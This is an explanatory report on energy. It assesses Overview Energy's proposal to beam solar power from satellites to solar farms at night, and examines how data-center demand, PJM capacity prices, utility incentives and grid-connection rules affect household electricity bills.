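Satellites might be able to run solar farms at night, but not on the scale that Al-Shakarchi described in Detroit. The country's solar farms could take in enough light at night to meet a quarter of the growth in demand, but supplying it would take roughly 60,000 of Overview Energy's planned satellites. So far the company has beamed power only from an airplane, and its price claims depend on much cheaper launches.

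### From orbit to the grid

Overview plans to put its satellites in geosynchronous orbit, 36,000 km (22,000 miles) up, where they circle at the speed of Earth's rotation and so stay over the same region. According to Overview Energy, a satellite there gets sunlight more than 99% of the time and can see about a third of Earth. The system would work in four steps:

1. Solar cells on the satellite turn sunlight into electricity, with concentrators directing extra light onto them.
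2. Hundreds of laser modules turn the electricity into near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of what people can see.
3. A beacon at a solar farm shines infrared light upward. The satellite locks onto it and aims its beam at the farm.
4. The farm's ordinary panels turn the light into electricity, which reaches the grid through the farm's existing connection.

Every step loses energy. The table gives a rough estimate for clear weather. It uses 65% for the laser's efficiency, the midpoint of the 60 to 70% reported in Arena Magazine's *Making Space Lasers Boring*. The article's author is a friend of Overview's founder, Marc Berte, and discloses a family investment in the company. The other efficiencies are assumptions based on ordinary equipment.

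| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 100 units of sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Solar cells in orbit | 22% | 22 |
| Lasers | 65% | 14 |
| Optics and clear air | 85% | 12 |
| Light that lands on panels, not between or beside them | 50% | 6 |
| Panels on the ground | 40% | 2.4 |

Overview's own numbers imply a higher efficiency than the table does. The company expects a satellite the size of two football fields to deliver at least 1 MW of electricity. If that whole area collects sunlight, it receives about 14.6 MW, so roughly 7% is delivered as electricity. To reach 7%, nearly all of the light would have to land on panels, and the other stages would have to be somewhat more efficient than in the table.

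At 2.4 to 7% efficiency, a square meter of collector in orbit would deliver an average of 33 to 95 watts. A square meter of panel in a sunny field averages about 50 watts over the year, counting nights. The main advantage of orbit is that power is available after dark, since the energy per panel isn't dramatically higher.

### Why infrared, and what the beam would be like

Most earlier designs used microwaves, which pass through clouds and don't need such precise aim. But longer wavelengths spread more as they travel, and the microwaves in these designs have wavelengths tens of thousands of times longer than near-infrared light, so they need a far larger transmitter. Berte said in SpaceNews' *Overview Energy demonstrates technologies for space solar power* that using infrared reduces the transmitter from hundreds of meters across to about half a meter.

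Microwaves also need special antennas on the ground, which produce no power without a beam. The US limit on exposure to radio waves is about 10 watts per square meter, according to Arena Magazine, so delivering 1 GW within that limit would take 100 square kilometers of antennas. An infrared beam can use solar panels that already earn money during the day.

Berte puts the infrared beam's peak intensity at 350 watts per square meter, about a third of full sunlight. At that intensity, a solar farm could produce about two thirds of its full daytime output, because silicon converts near-infrared light into electricity about twice as efficiently as it converts sunlight. Much of sunlight is at wavelengths that silicon uses poorly.

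Each satellite's beam would be 2 to 5 km wide at the ground. If a satellite sends down about 2 MW of light, even the narrowest beam provides only about 0.6 watts per square meter, so nearly 600 satellites would have to aim at the same farm to reach 350.

The number of satellites also matters for safety. CleanTechnica's *US Air Force Sets Its Sights On Space Solar Power* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its beam is "never more intense than the sun". That doesn't rule out eye damage, because staring at the sun is harmful. The usual international limit for staring at a single near-infrared laser is roughly 20 to 30 watts per square meter. One satellite's beam would be far below that, but the combined light from dozens of satellites could exceed it if they were so close together that the eye focused them onto the same spot. Berte's assurance that people could safely stare into the beam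 all day therefore depends on how the satellites are spaced, and regulators would need to check it.

Al-Shakarchi says there is "no chance" that anyone could use the system as a weapon. Berte's estimate supports this claim: a laser that melts steel needs to be about 1,200 times as intense as the system's beam. Henry Hertzfeld, a space policy researcher at George Washington University, says in *This far-out idea could enable solar panels to work at night* that even a harmless beam could interfere with communications or flight navigation.

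Heavy cloud blocks near-infrared light. Overview would then point the satellite at another solar farm with clear skies, which would do more to protect the company's sales than the cloudy region's power supply. A data center under a week of winter cloud would need power from elsewhere, over transmission lines that may already be full.

### What Overview has tested

In November 2025, Overview beamed power to the ground from a Cessna Caravan flying at about 5,000 meters. Standard solar panels were the receiver, according to Enlit World. Berte told SpaceNews that the aircraft transmitted "multiple thousands of watts". That figure appears to be the power of the light, so the panels would have produced less electricity.

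The company described the flight as the world's first high-power transfer from a moving platform. TechSpot notes that it closely resembled an experiment that Japan Space Systems ran from a jet in late 2024. The flight is still useful evidence that the equipment can find a receiver and stay on target from a moving aircraft. From geosynchronous orbit, the receiver would be about 7,000 times farther away, and the beam would have to stay within a few hundred meters of the receiver's center.

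The next test is due in early 2028, when a small satellite is to share a SpaceX rocket to low Earth orbit. It will carry the same types of lasers and optics and handle "many kilowatts". The satellite will orbit only a few hundred kilometers up and cross the sky in minutes, so it can test the equipment in space but can't show that a farm would receive steady power all night.

Overview hopes to launch its first working satellite to geosynchronous orbit as soon as 2030 and expects to begin selling power that year. One satellite would deliver about a thousandth of the gigawatt Meta has reserved. The full gigawatt could take another decade, according to a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). In December 2025 the company had about 25 employees and had raised nearly $20 million in two seed rounds, so it still has to raise most of the money it needs.

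### Does Meta have to buy anything?

Neither Meta nor Overview Energy has disclosed any obligation for Meta to buy electricity. Overview Energy (2026) calls the April deal a "capacity reservation agreement" that gives Meta "early access" to as much as 1 GW. Meta's *Powering AI, Strengthening the Grid* (2026) says that deliveries could start as early as 2030 if the 2028 demonstration succeeds. Rigzone's *Meta Agrees Offtakes with Space Solar, Long-Duration Storage Startups* describes a "potential purchase", although "Offtakes" in its headline suggests a firmer commitment.

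The contract could contain stronger commitments, such as a deposit or a duty to buy if Overview meets certain targets. Latitude Media's *Meta makes a bid for space-based solar* reports that Meta declined to discuss any upfront payment or the expected price of the power. Meta also said it was still evaluating how it would use the energy. The Next Web's *Meta signs a deal to beam solar energy from space* argues that if the satellites never work, Meta loses only what it cost to sign.

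The deal is therefore weak evidence that the technology will work, though it shows a large customer is interested. On the same day, Meta reserved up to 1 GW of batteries from Noon Energy, which are designed to run for 100 hours and could also supply power at night. Meta had already contracted for more than 30 GW of clean and renewable energy.

### A quarter of load growth

Al-Shakarchi's claim needs enough solar farms to receive the light and enough satellites to send it. The country had roughly 150 GW of utility-scale solar at the end of 2025. Nights average 12 hours, or 4,380 hours a year, and the beam could run a farm at about two thirds of its daytime maximum:

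150 GW × 4,380 hours × 2/3 = about 440 billion kilowatt-hours a year

If clouds block a third of that, about 290 billion kilowatt-hours are left. Americans use about 4,200 billion a year. Growth of 25% over the decade would add 1,050 billion, and a quarter of that is about 260 billion. The existing farms could just about provide this, and there will be more of them by 2030. Some are too small for a beam 2 km wide and would miss much of its light, but Al-Shakarchi is probably still right about the ground equipment.

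The satellites are a much bigger problem. Delivering 260 billion kilowatt-hours during the night takes an average of about 60 GW, or 60,000 satellites at 1 MW each. A forecast of peak load leads to nearly the same figure. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, expected in its 2025 long-term assessment that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years and winter peak demand by 246 GW. A quarter of that growth is 56 to 62 GW.

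The September feature describes "thousands of satellites". Five thousand of them, at 1 MW each, would supply about 2% of the decade's growth at night. For the same number to supply a quarter, each would have to deliver about 12 MW. Berte has said the company might later make its satellites larger, but at most twice as large. Even then, supplying a quarter would take about 30,000 satellites.

| Goal | Satellites at 1 MW each | Total mass | Starship launches |
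|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's full reservation, 1 GW | 1,000 | 12,000 tonnes | about 125 |
| A quarter of load growth, 60 GW | 60,000 | 720,000 tonnes | about 7,500 |

The masses are based on Berte's statement that each satellite would weigh about twice as much as a large communications satellite, which would make it roughly 12 tonnes. The launch numbers assume that SpaceX's Starship, which is still in development, carries 100 tonnes to low orbit and that the satellites then use their own electric thrusters to reach their final orbit. Without those thrusters, the rocket would need refueling in orbit. NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024), a study of two other designs, assumed 12 refueling launches for each trip to geosynchronous orbit.

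If the first working satellite launches in 2030 and the decade ends in 2036, Overview would have about six years to launch the rest. It would need to launch 10,000 satellites a year on 1,250 Starship flights, 12 times the 104 launches a year that NASA assumed. Hertzfeld doubts that there will be enough launch capacity, and other companies are also planning huge satellite fleets.

Geosynchronous orbit would also get crowded. It now contains nearly 1,000 objects, according to Advisor Perspectives, so the satellites for Meta alone would double the total. Sixty thousand satellites spread around the entire orbit would be about 4 km apart on average, whereas a satellite there today usually has a slot tens of kilometers wide.

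### Can it compete with natural gas?

In Detroit, Al-Shakarchi said cheaper, reusable rockets had made the system "competitive with something like natural gas". The cost of gas power depends on the kind of plant. In 2025 the investment bank Lazard estimated that power from a new combined-cycle plant cost roughly $50 to $110 per megawatt-hour. For peaking plants, which run when demand is high, the range was about $150 to $250. Overview's executives made a narrower claim in September, that they could beat peaking plants by the mid-2030s.

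Overview has published a chart of how the price of its power would vary with launch costs. According to Advisor Perspectives, the chart shows that the power would cost about $135 per megawatt-hour if launches cost $1,000 per kilogram, and about $40 if they cost $200. At $135, it would be cheaper than power from a peaking plant but not from a combined-cycle plant. At $40, it would be cheaper than both.

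Launch prices are currently much higher. A weather satellite that flew on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy in June 2024 cost $30,500 per kilogram to launch, which the column translates into more than $4,100 per megawatt-hour. That comparison is harsh because the satellite used only a fraction of the rocket's maximum capacity. With a full load, the column estimates a launch price of $4,000 per kilogram and a power price of $540 per megawatt-hour. The column scales the power price in proportion to launch cost, but a straight line through the chart's two points gives about $490. Both are more than five times the roughly $90 the column uses for solar with batteries on the ground.

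Berte is relying on Starship to bring the launch price down to $1,000 per kilogram. But the price of shared flights to low orbit had risen from about $5,000 to $6,500 per kilogram by December 2025, according to Arena Magazine. In a study, two engineering companies and Imperial College London predict a price of $747 to $1,046 by 2040. On Overview's chart, those launch prices correspond to electricity at about $105 to $140 per megawatt-hour, still more than solar with batteries. One of the companies, Space Solar, is developing its own system, so the study is unlikely to be biased against the idea.

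The satellites would also have to sell power nearly all the time. At $1,000 per kilogram, launching a 12-tonne satellite costs $12 million. If it delivers 1 MW without a break for 15 years, the launch alone adds about $91 to each megawatt-hour, before interest or the cost of building the satellite. If it can sell only half the time, the launch adds $183. This weakens the comparison with peaking plants, whose power is expensive largely because they sit idle so much, as a satellite would if it ran only at the peak.

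NASA independently studied solar power from space, but its study covered microwave systems assembled in orbit. It estimated that its two designs would produce power at $610 and $1,590 per megawatt-hour in 2050, between 12 and 80 times the cost of renewable power on the ground. Assuming several improvements together, including launches at $500 per kilogram, cheaper manufacturing and hardware that lasts 15 years, the estimates fell to $40 and $80. Overview avoids some of the expenses in NASA's designs because it needs no assembly in orbit and no new receivers. But it has to deal with clouds, and no one has built its satellites in quantity.

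A 2025 study in the journal Joule was more favorable. According to New Space Economy, it found that one design could cut the total cost of Europe's power system by 7 to 15% and its need for batteries by more than 70%, if costs and performance improve greatly. The study found the other design it examined uneconomical. Amory Lovins, the physicist who co-founded the energy think tank RMI, told the September feature that Overview's technology might work but that he had "serious doubts the economics do".

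Company officials accept that the first megawatts will be expensive but expect launch prices to fall sharply over the next decade. Overview's claim that it can compete with gas currently depends on that forecast. Mike Griffin, a former NASA administrator who advises Overview and has followed such proposals for 48 years, told SpaceNews that this was the first he had seen that he thought might work. The strongest economic point in Overview's favor is that the usual $90 comparison is generally for batteries that run for about four hours, and supplying solar power all night from batteries costs more. But batteries are getting cheaper too, and utilities can buy them now.

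### Charging home batteries twice

A home battery that discharges in the evening may be nearly empty by midnight. If Overview refilled it overnight, as Al-Shakarchi suggested, the battery could discharge again at breakfast time, when demand peaks on cold mornings.

The amount of power needed is manageable. Refilling batteries with 4 GWh, about what Sunrun's customers could spare, takes roughly 4.4 GWh because of losses. Over eight hours, that requires 550 MW, or 550 satellites delivering 1 MW each.

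But a battery can recharge from any power plant with spare capacity at 3 a.m. On most nights many plants have some, and their power costs far less than $135 per megawatt-hour. Satellites would add the most during a long cold spell, when demand stays high all night and other plants have little left. They would need clear skies, so they would have to fill the batteries before a storm's clouds arrive. A second cycle every day would also wear the batteries out faster, and somebody would have to pay their owners for that.

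### Is this flexibility?

Overview's satellites would be new power plants, so strictly speaking they aren't flexibility, but they would raise grid utilization. A solar farm that produces 25% of its maximum annual output could reach about 47% if beams ran it at two thirds of full output at night and clouds blocked a third of them. That would nearly double its energy, whereas the September feature mentions more than tripling it. Tripling would require the farm to run at full output all night, every night.

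The ability to redirect a beam is the system's closest equivalent to grid flexibility. CleanTechnica calls the system a "roaming peaker plant" because a satellite could serve Texas in one hour and California in the next. This could help when regions are short of power at different times. But if a heat wave covers both states, the same megawatt can't serve both, and a planner who counted it twice would be short of supply.

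Overview also says it could bypass congested transmission lines. That works only if a suitable solar farm is on the same side of the bottleneck as the customer, because nighttime power from a farm on the far side would have to use the same congested lines.

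## Would fuller use of the grid lower household bills?

Fuller use of the grid lowers household bills when new customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Data centers probably did so in much of the country up to 2024. Since then, the data center growth that PJM expects has helped raise its capacity price to more than ten times its earlier level, and households pay that price too. Keeping data centers off the grid at times of peak demand would help, but utilities can keep part of any savings.

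### How far prices have risen

Powell said in Detroit that electric rates had risen about 35% in five years, and Fortune has put the rise at about 40%. Both figures are plausible and may differ only in their starting year. Households paid an average of about 13.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 13.7 cents in 2021, according to the Energy Information Administration. A price of 18.4 cents in 2026 would be about 40% above the 2020 average and about 35% above the 2021 average.

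Inflation accounts for most of the rise in household electricity prices. The average price reached about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, up 25% from 2020, while consumer prices rose about 21%. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, calculate that rates for all customers were flat after inflation from 2021 to 2024. But rates had risen only 0.2% a year from 2014 to 2020, so electricity had been getting cheaper in real terms. The change was bound to be noticeable. In 2025 the household price rose by about 5%, nearly twice the rate of inflation.

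Electricity price increases up to 2024 were concentrated in the Northeast and on the West Coast. California's average price rose 40% from 2019 to 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs, while the state had little growth in data centers. In Virginia, where data centers use over 20% of the electricity, the price increase was close to the national average.

### How extra sales can lower rates

A utility's fixed costs are those that don't depend on how much it sells, such as paying for plants and lines. Its variable costs, mostly fuel and purchased power, rise with each unit sold:

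average rate = fixed costs ÷ sales + variable cost per unit

Suppose a utility sells 10 terawatt-hours (10 billion kilowatt-hours) a year, with annual fixed costs of $1 billion and variable costs of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 2 terawatt-hours of annual demand, or about 230 MW around the clock.

| Case | Fixed costs per year | Sales | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 14.0 cents |
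| Data center, nothing built | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | 12.3 cents |
| Data center, $200 million of new fixed costs | $1.2 billion | 12 TWh | 14.0 cents |
| Data center, $300 million of new fixed costs | $1.3 billion | 12 TWh | 14.8 cents |

The break-even is $200 million because existing customers already pay 10 cents in fixed costs per kilowatt-hour, so new sales can add up to 10 cents of fixed costs per kilowatt-hour without raising the average. Flexibility helps by keeping the new fixed costs low.

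But a lower average rate doesn't guarantee lower household bills. Large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes do, partly because they take steady power at high voltage and so cost less to serve. If this data center pays 8 cents, it covers its 4 cents of variable cost and contributes $80 million a year to fixed costs. If serving it adds $100 million a year of fixed costs, the average rate still falls to 13.2 cents, but the rate for everyone else rises to 14.2 cents.

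The variable cost can also go up. When demand grows faster than supply, operators run more expensive plants and wholesale prices rise. If the utility builds nothing, an increase of about 1.7 cents in the variable cost would cancel the whole saving.

The Brattle study for GridLab and the Utilize Coalition gives the most direct estimate of what flexibility is worth. Latitude Media reports that if a typical mid-size utility met 1 GW of growth with flexible data centers and devices such as home batteries, its rates would be 4.8% lower than if it only built new plants and lines. Rates could still rise from today's level in either case. Brattle put the national saving at more than $110 billion over a decade. Spread over all the electricity Americans use, that is roughly a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $28 a year for a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours. The saving is worthwhile,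 but few households would notice it after a 35% increase.

### PJM's capacity price

PJM's capacity price rose more than elevenfold in two auctions and has stayed near that level since. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) lists the prices in the table below. The last column gives the cost that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centers. Each delivery year starts in June.

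| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The $9.3 billion attributed to data centers is 63% of that auction's total cost. Gioino, citing the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), describes the 63% as data centers' share of the price increase, but $9.3 billion would be about three quarters of the $12.5 billion increase from the year before. According to BTW Media, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, put the data center total for the four later auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46% of all charges.

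The monitor compares what each auction cost with what it would have cost if the load forecast had left out data centers. Of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that were forecast but not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Slides by the power company NRG (2025) show that PJM's forecast peak for that year was about 5,250 MW higher than in the previous auction, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase. Power plants and other suppliers offered only about 950 MW more than before.

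High prices should attract new plants, but so far they have attracted few. According to the New Jersey investigation, this is because obstacles outside the market slow construction and investors have doubts about both the data center forecasts and PJM's plans to change its rules. PJM attributes its shortage to data centers combined with supply chain problems. Data centers account for most of the new demand, but slow construction is a large part of why meeting that demand became so expensive.

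A household that accounts for 2 kW of the capacity PJM buys would have paid about $21 for it in 2024/25 and $197 in 2025/26, an increase of nearly $15 a month. IEEFA's estimates are similar, at roughly $16 a month in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland. Gioino presents those as the effect of data centers alone, but they seem closer to the effect of the whole price increase.

Customers have not yet paid most of the $29.4 billion. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) describes it as the cost over roughly the past two years, but that is when PJM held the auctions. Customers pay during the delivery years, which run until May 2029. Households share the cost with businesses, and some utilities avoid much of it, since those with their own plants or private contracts don't pay the auction price on all their load (PJM, 2025).

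Capacity is also only one part of the wholesale bill. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reported in August that PJM's total wholesale costs so far in 2026 had risen 46% to $56.7 billion, an increase of about $18 billion. Data centers' 9% share is about $5.1 billion. If that share includes everything that data centers added, other causes, such as higher energy prices, must explain most of the increase.

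The monitor's figures also suggest how much PJM's customers could save if data centers stayed off the peak, but a small amount of flexibility might save them nothing at first. Federal regulators have capped the capacity price. The 2027/28 auction reached that cap but still fell about 6.5 GW short of PJM's reliability requirement. If the peak had been 1 GW lower, roughly the amount that Sunrun, Tesla and Renew Home have offered in PJM, the grid would have been more reliable, but the price would probably have stayed at the cap. The next auction also reached the cap, with a larger shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

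Correcting the forecast could have a bigger effect. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state ratepayer advocates and the monitor want PJM to delay the auction planned for December 2026 until it removes data centers from the forecast. They warn that holding the auction as planned could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Removing data centers from an auction saves everyone else money only if the data centers get their capacity elsewhere or cut back when capacity is short.

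### What studies of retail rates have found

Several studies suggest that growth in electricity demand lowered rates in the past. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew. But developers may choose to build data centers in states with cheap power, so this doesn't show that data centers made power cheaper.

Watten and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, used the 1947 plan for the interstate highway system to try to separate cause from effect. Telecom companies laid much of their fiber-optic cable along interstates, and data centers need fast fiber, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centers. The researchers argue that, once they account for population and economic output, the plan should affect today's electricity prices only through data centers.

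They estimate that each 10% increase in data center capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160% from 2019 to 2024, which implies rates about 6% lower than they would have been without that growth. They attribute this partly to fixed costs being spread over more electricity sales and partly to new power plants that were cheaper than the existing mix.

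The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Data centers used only about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, after more than doubling in five years, so they added perhaps 2.5% to total sales. In the example above, 2.5% more sales with nothing built would lower the average rate by about 1.7%. Cheaper new plants would have to account for most of the remaining effect, which is a lot to expect from such a small increase in demand. Highway mileage is also a fairly weak predictor of where data centers went, though the researchers used a test that allows for this. Large, open states might have both more planned highway and cheap wind power, but the result held when the researchers accounted for new generation of each type, which partly answers that objection.

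The study's data end in 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if shortages of turbines and transformers make new supply expensive, or if the forecast data centers never arrive. The monitor describes much the same conditions in PJM.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite result for future growth. It models 371 announced projects in Texas, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030. In the main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, which would add about $25 to the monthly bill of a home using 1,500 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and charges for new transmission for 32%.

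The estimate ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which of five years' weather the model uses. Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centers reduces the estimate to 0.92 cents. Even a quarter of the announced data center load would produce about 60% of the wholesale part of the increase.

Zhou and colleagues assume that data centers run almost constantly, so they don't test flexibility. Cutting demand in the most expensive hours should reduce the data centers' effect on wholesale prices. But it could also shift costs to households, because Texas divides transmission costs among customers according to their demand at the summer peaks. Data centers that stop drawing power during those peaks can avoid much of the charge. The increase that Zhou and colleagues estimate rises to 1.87 cents when data centers don't share in transmission costs. Flexible data centers could have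 a similar effect unless they also reduce the need for new lines or Texas changes how it divides the costs.

The two studies are compatible if prices rise while supply catches up and fall later. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which uses county data from 2010 to 2024, finds that new generating capacity follows the first data centers by about three years. If new data centers keep arriving, a region's prices could stay high for much longer than that. Flexibility would be most valuable to households while prices are high.

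The effect on household bills also depends on how a state sells electricity. Where a regulated utility owns its plants, households pay its average costs, so they can benefit from extra sales even if the next plant is expensive. In Texas and many PJM states, the price households pay for supply follows the wholesale market, so scarcity raises the price of every kilowatt-hour.

That helps explain why the reports of lower or steady bills come mainly from regulated utilities. In May, Georgia's regulators approved a plan that lowers the typical household's rates by about $50 a year (Steidler, *Data Centers Start to Drive Residential Electricity Bills Down*). Georgia Power also expects its 3,200 MW contract with OpenAI to reduce bills (Marcellus Drilling News, *Georgia Power Deal Proves Data Centers Can LOWER Your Bill*, 2026). Indiana Michigan Power has asked to cut its base rates, which it attributes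 to growth from large customers, including data centers (thinc.blog, 2026). Alabama Power has guaranteed that residents' bills won't rise because of data centers, but Hedgepeth questions whether it can keep that promise (*Proposed Data Centers Could Use More Electricity Than All Alabama Homes Combined*, 2026).

These are real reductions or formal commitments, but the explanation for them comes from the utilities. The reductions and commitments also depend on the data centers staying. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for an environmental law group, warns that other customers would probably have to pay for the expansion if the expected data centers didn't appear.

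Household bills can rise even when costs are divided fairly, if total costs grow fast enough. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that the state's rates were charging data centers appropriately for the costs they caused, but it projected that data center growth could still add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040.

Some, including the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, reject any link between data centers and bills, according to Gioino. The evidence on national retail rates up to 2024 mostly supports them. But a link to PJM's capacity price since then is hard to deny, because data centers account for nearly all of the growth in the forecast peak. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3, cautions that there are few quantitative studies, most of which look backward and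 rely on correlation.

### Who keeps the savings

Regulators generally let an investor-owned utility earn a return on what it builds. If a utility spends $1 billion on a plant, raises half of the money from shareholders and is allowed to earn 10% on their half, the shareholders earn about $50 million in the first year. If the utility instead pays households $20 million for the use of their batteries, it can usually recover the $20 million but earns no profit on it, unless regulators reward it for saving money.

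The incentive to build is especially strong while demand is growing. Brattle (2025) expected growth to require unprecedented construction spending and to bring another large round of requests for rate increases. Investor-owned utilities kept about 14.6% of their revenue as profit in 2025, up from an average of 12.8% in 2021–24. Moneywise reported these figures from the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group critical of utilities. Utilities' profit margins rose while bills were rising, but the figures don't show that data centers caused the higher margins.

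Savings can also disappear in a rate case, the proceeding in which regulators set a utility's prices. Burgess (2026), of the consultancy Current Energy Group, argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures to lock in higher rates.

Suppose the utility in the earlier example now has $1.1 billion of fixed costs and sells 12 terawatt-hours a year. Its average rate should be about 13.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If regulators divide the new costs by the old sales of 10 terawatt-hours, they will set the rate at 15 cents. Customers' rates will then rise when they should have fallen, and the utility will collect $220 million a year more than its costs until the next rate case. Some states require utilities to refund such surpluses. Elsewhere, regulators can prevent them by using up-to-date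 sales figures, which in this example would lower bills as much as avoiding a large construction project.

In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, Pomerantz (2026) wants governments to offer faster connections to data centers that pay for power in ways that lower everyone's rates, and expects utilities to resist. Some developers are already choosing to build off the grid instead. Amazon is planning a 7.6 GW data center in West Texas with its own gas plants and no grid connection. Such a project wouldn't raise PJM's capacity price or require new public lines, but it also wouldn't help pay for the existing grid.

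### Do data centers pay their full costs?

Regulators group customers into classes, such as homes, small businesses and factories, and divide the utility's costs among them. If data centers have their own class, regulators can more easily charge them for the substations and power plants they need, instead of spreading those costs across other customers. In an October Consumer Reports survey cited by Gioino, 84% of people said they would support a separate category for large users.

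A separate class works best for costs that regulators can trace to a particular customer, but it doesn't protect households from a higher price in PJM's auction. "Everyone pays those costs," Ari Peskoe, who directs the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative, told NPR.

Even when costs can be traced, outsiders can seldom check who pays them. Peskoe said there is no single national figure, partly because confidentiality agreements hide what many data centers pay. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), which reviews nearly 50 proceedings, questions utilities' claims that they keep data center costs away from other customers. Protection also varies by state. Mississippi's legislature has removed the standard safeguards, and Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* recommends exit fees and direct assignment of some costs to data centers there.

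Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal spent about a year investigating seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix. *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), a release from Warren's office, says the companies promised early on to pay their "fair share". Popli (2026) reported on 8 October, in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers*, that the senators' final report accuses the major technology companies of misleading the public about costs and benefits. Warren's own release, distributed by Targeted News Service, went further, saying the companies had revealed they were "not paying their full costs".

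That headline rests on the narrower finding that none of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for all new energy infrastructure needed only because of its data centers, according to InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Popli's article. The companies said they would cover the direct cost of serving their sites, but added that new plants and lines could also benefit other customers.

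Their argument is reasonable for a transmission line that also relieves an old bottleneck. It is weaker for a power plant that a utility would not otherwise need for ten years, because other customers would be paying early for something of little use to them. The refusals show that the companies' promise of a "fair share" allows some of the cost to fall on other people, but not how much those people are paying.

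The report's main example is the utility Entergy's plan to buy a power plant in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The purchase could add $8 to $13 a month to the average customer's bill. Analysts attribute the purchase mainly to Meta's planned $50 billion data center, which would draw 4,500 MW, about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. Meta denies that its project is responsible for the cost.

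## Which rules and contracts decide whether flexibility is used?

A data center can use spare grid capacity only if its utility takes a promise to cut back into account when connecting it, and most utilities don't yet. Federal regulators rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads in October 2026, and the Texas curtailment law mainly covers emergencies. A few regions offer earlier connections to data centers that agree to curtailment, but some of these arrangements are temporary, so the utility still builds the equipment that flexibility could have replaced.

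### One connection request

A large customer has to ask the utility for a connection, and the utility then studies whether its lines and substations could serve the full request safely. Suppose a developer asks for 300 MW in a district whose lines can bring in 1,000 MW even after one of them fails. Existing load there peaks at 850 MW but exceeds 700 MW in only 60 hours a year. The study would usually go like this:

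1. The utility adds the data center to a computer model of the grid at its full 300 MW, in the hour when the rest of the district peaks.
2. The total comes to 1,150 MW, so the model shows an overload if a line fails.
3. Engineers list the equipment that would prevent the overload, such as another line and a larger transformer.
4. The developer puts up money or a financial guarantee and waits for construction.

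Pomerantz cites waits as long as five to seven years for large data centers. Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with developers for *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, a policy brief from Duke University's Nicholas Institute. They found that utilities' interconnection studies typically ignore any ability to cut back power use.

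Now suppose the developer commits to cutting the data center's demand to 150 MW within ten minutes of an order. The utility can then model the data center at 150 MW in the tightest hour, which brings the total to exactly 1,000 MW. The data center can connect once its own substation is ready, perhaps in two years, and it loses some power in at most 60 hours a year.

The utility also needs protection in case the data center doesn't cut its power use. A contract can set a penalty or let the utility disconnect the site remotely. PJM is introducing a service with such a penalty for data centers that share a site with a power plant, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. The customer reserves a fixed amount of grid power, PJM plans and buys capacity for only that amount, and the customer pays a penalty for exceeding it. Walsh and colleagues add that a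 study could treat a data center's failure to cut its use like the failure of a line or power plant, which planners already prepare for.

A temporary commitment to flexibility lets the developer start early, but the utility still builds the new line and then provides full service. Only a permanent commitment removes the need for the line. Either kind may still leave the region short of power plants, because regional demand can peak at a different hour from the district's. The contract therefore has to specify which shortages the data center must respond to.

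### What the Duke brief asks of states

Walsh and colleagues want each state to define flexible large loads as a separate class of customer. Joining would be voluntary, because many projects already in line would need a redesign and some data centers can't economically cut their power use. They suggest minimum commitments, which the table compares with results from the studies and trials described earlier.

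| Commitment | Suggested minimum | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of cut | 50% of contracted power | Software alone cut 25 to 40% in trials |
| Response time | 5 to 10 minutes | Software cut 30% in about 30 seconds in London |
| Length of each cut | 4 hours | One event at a site in PJM lasted 16 hours |
| Hours available per year | 2%, or about 175 | The average region needed 146 hours at 100 GW of new load |

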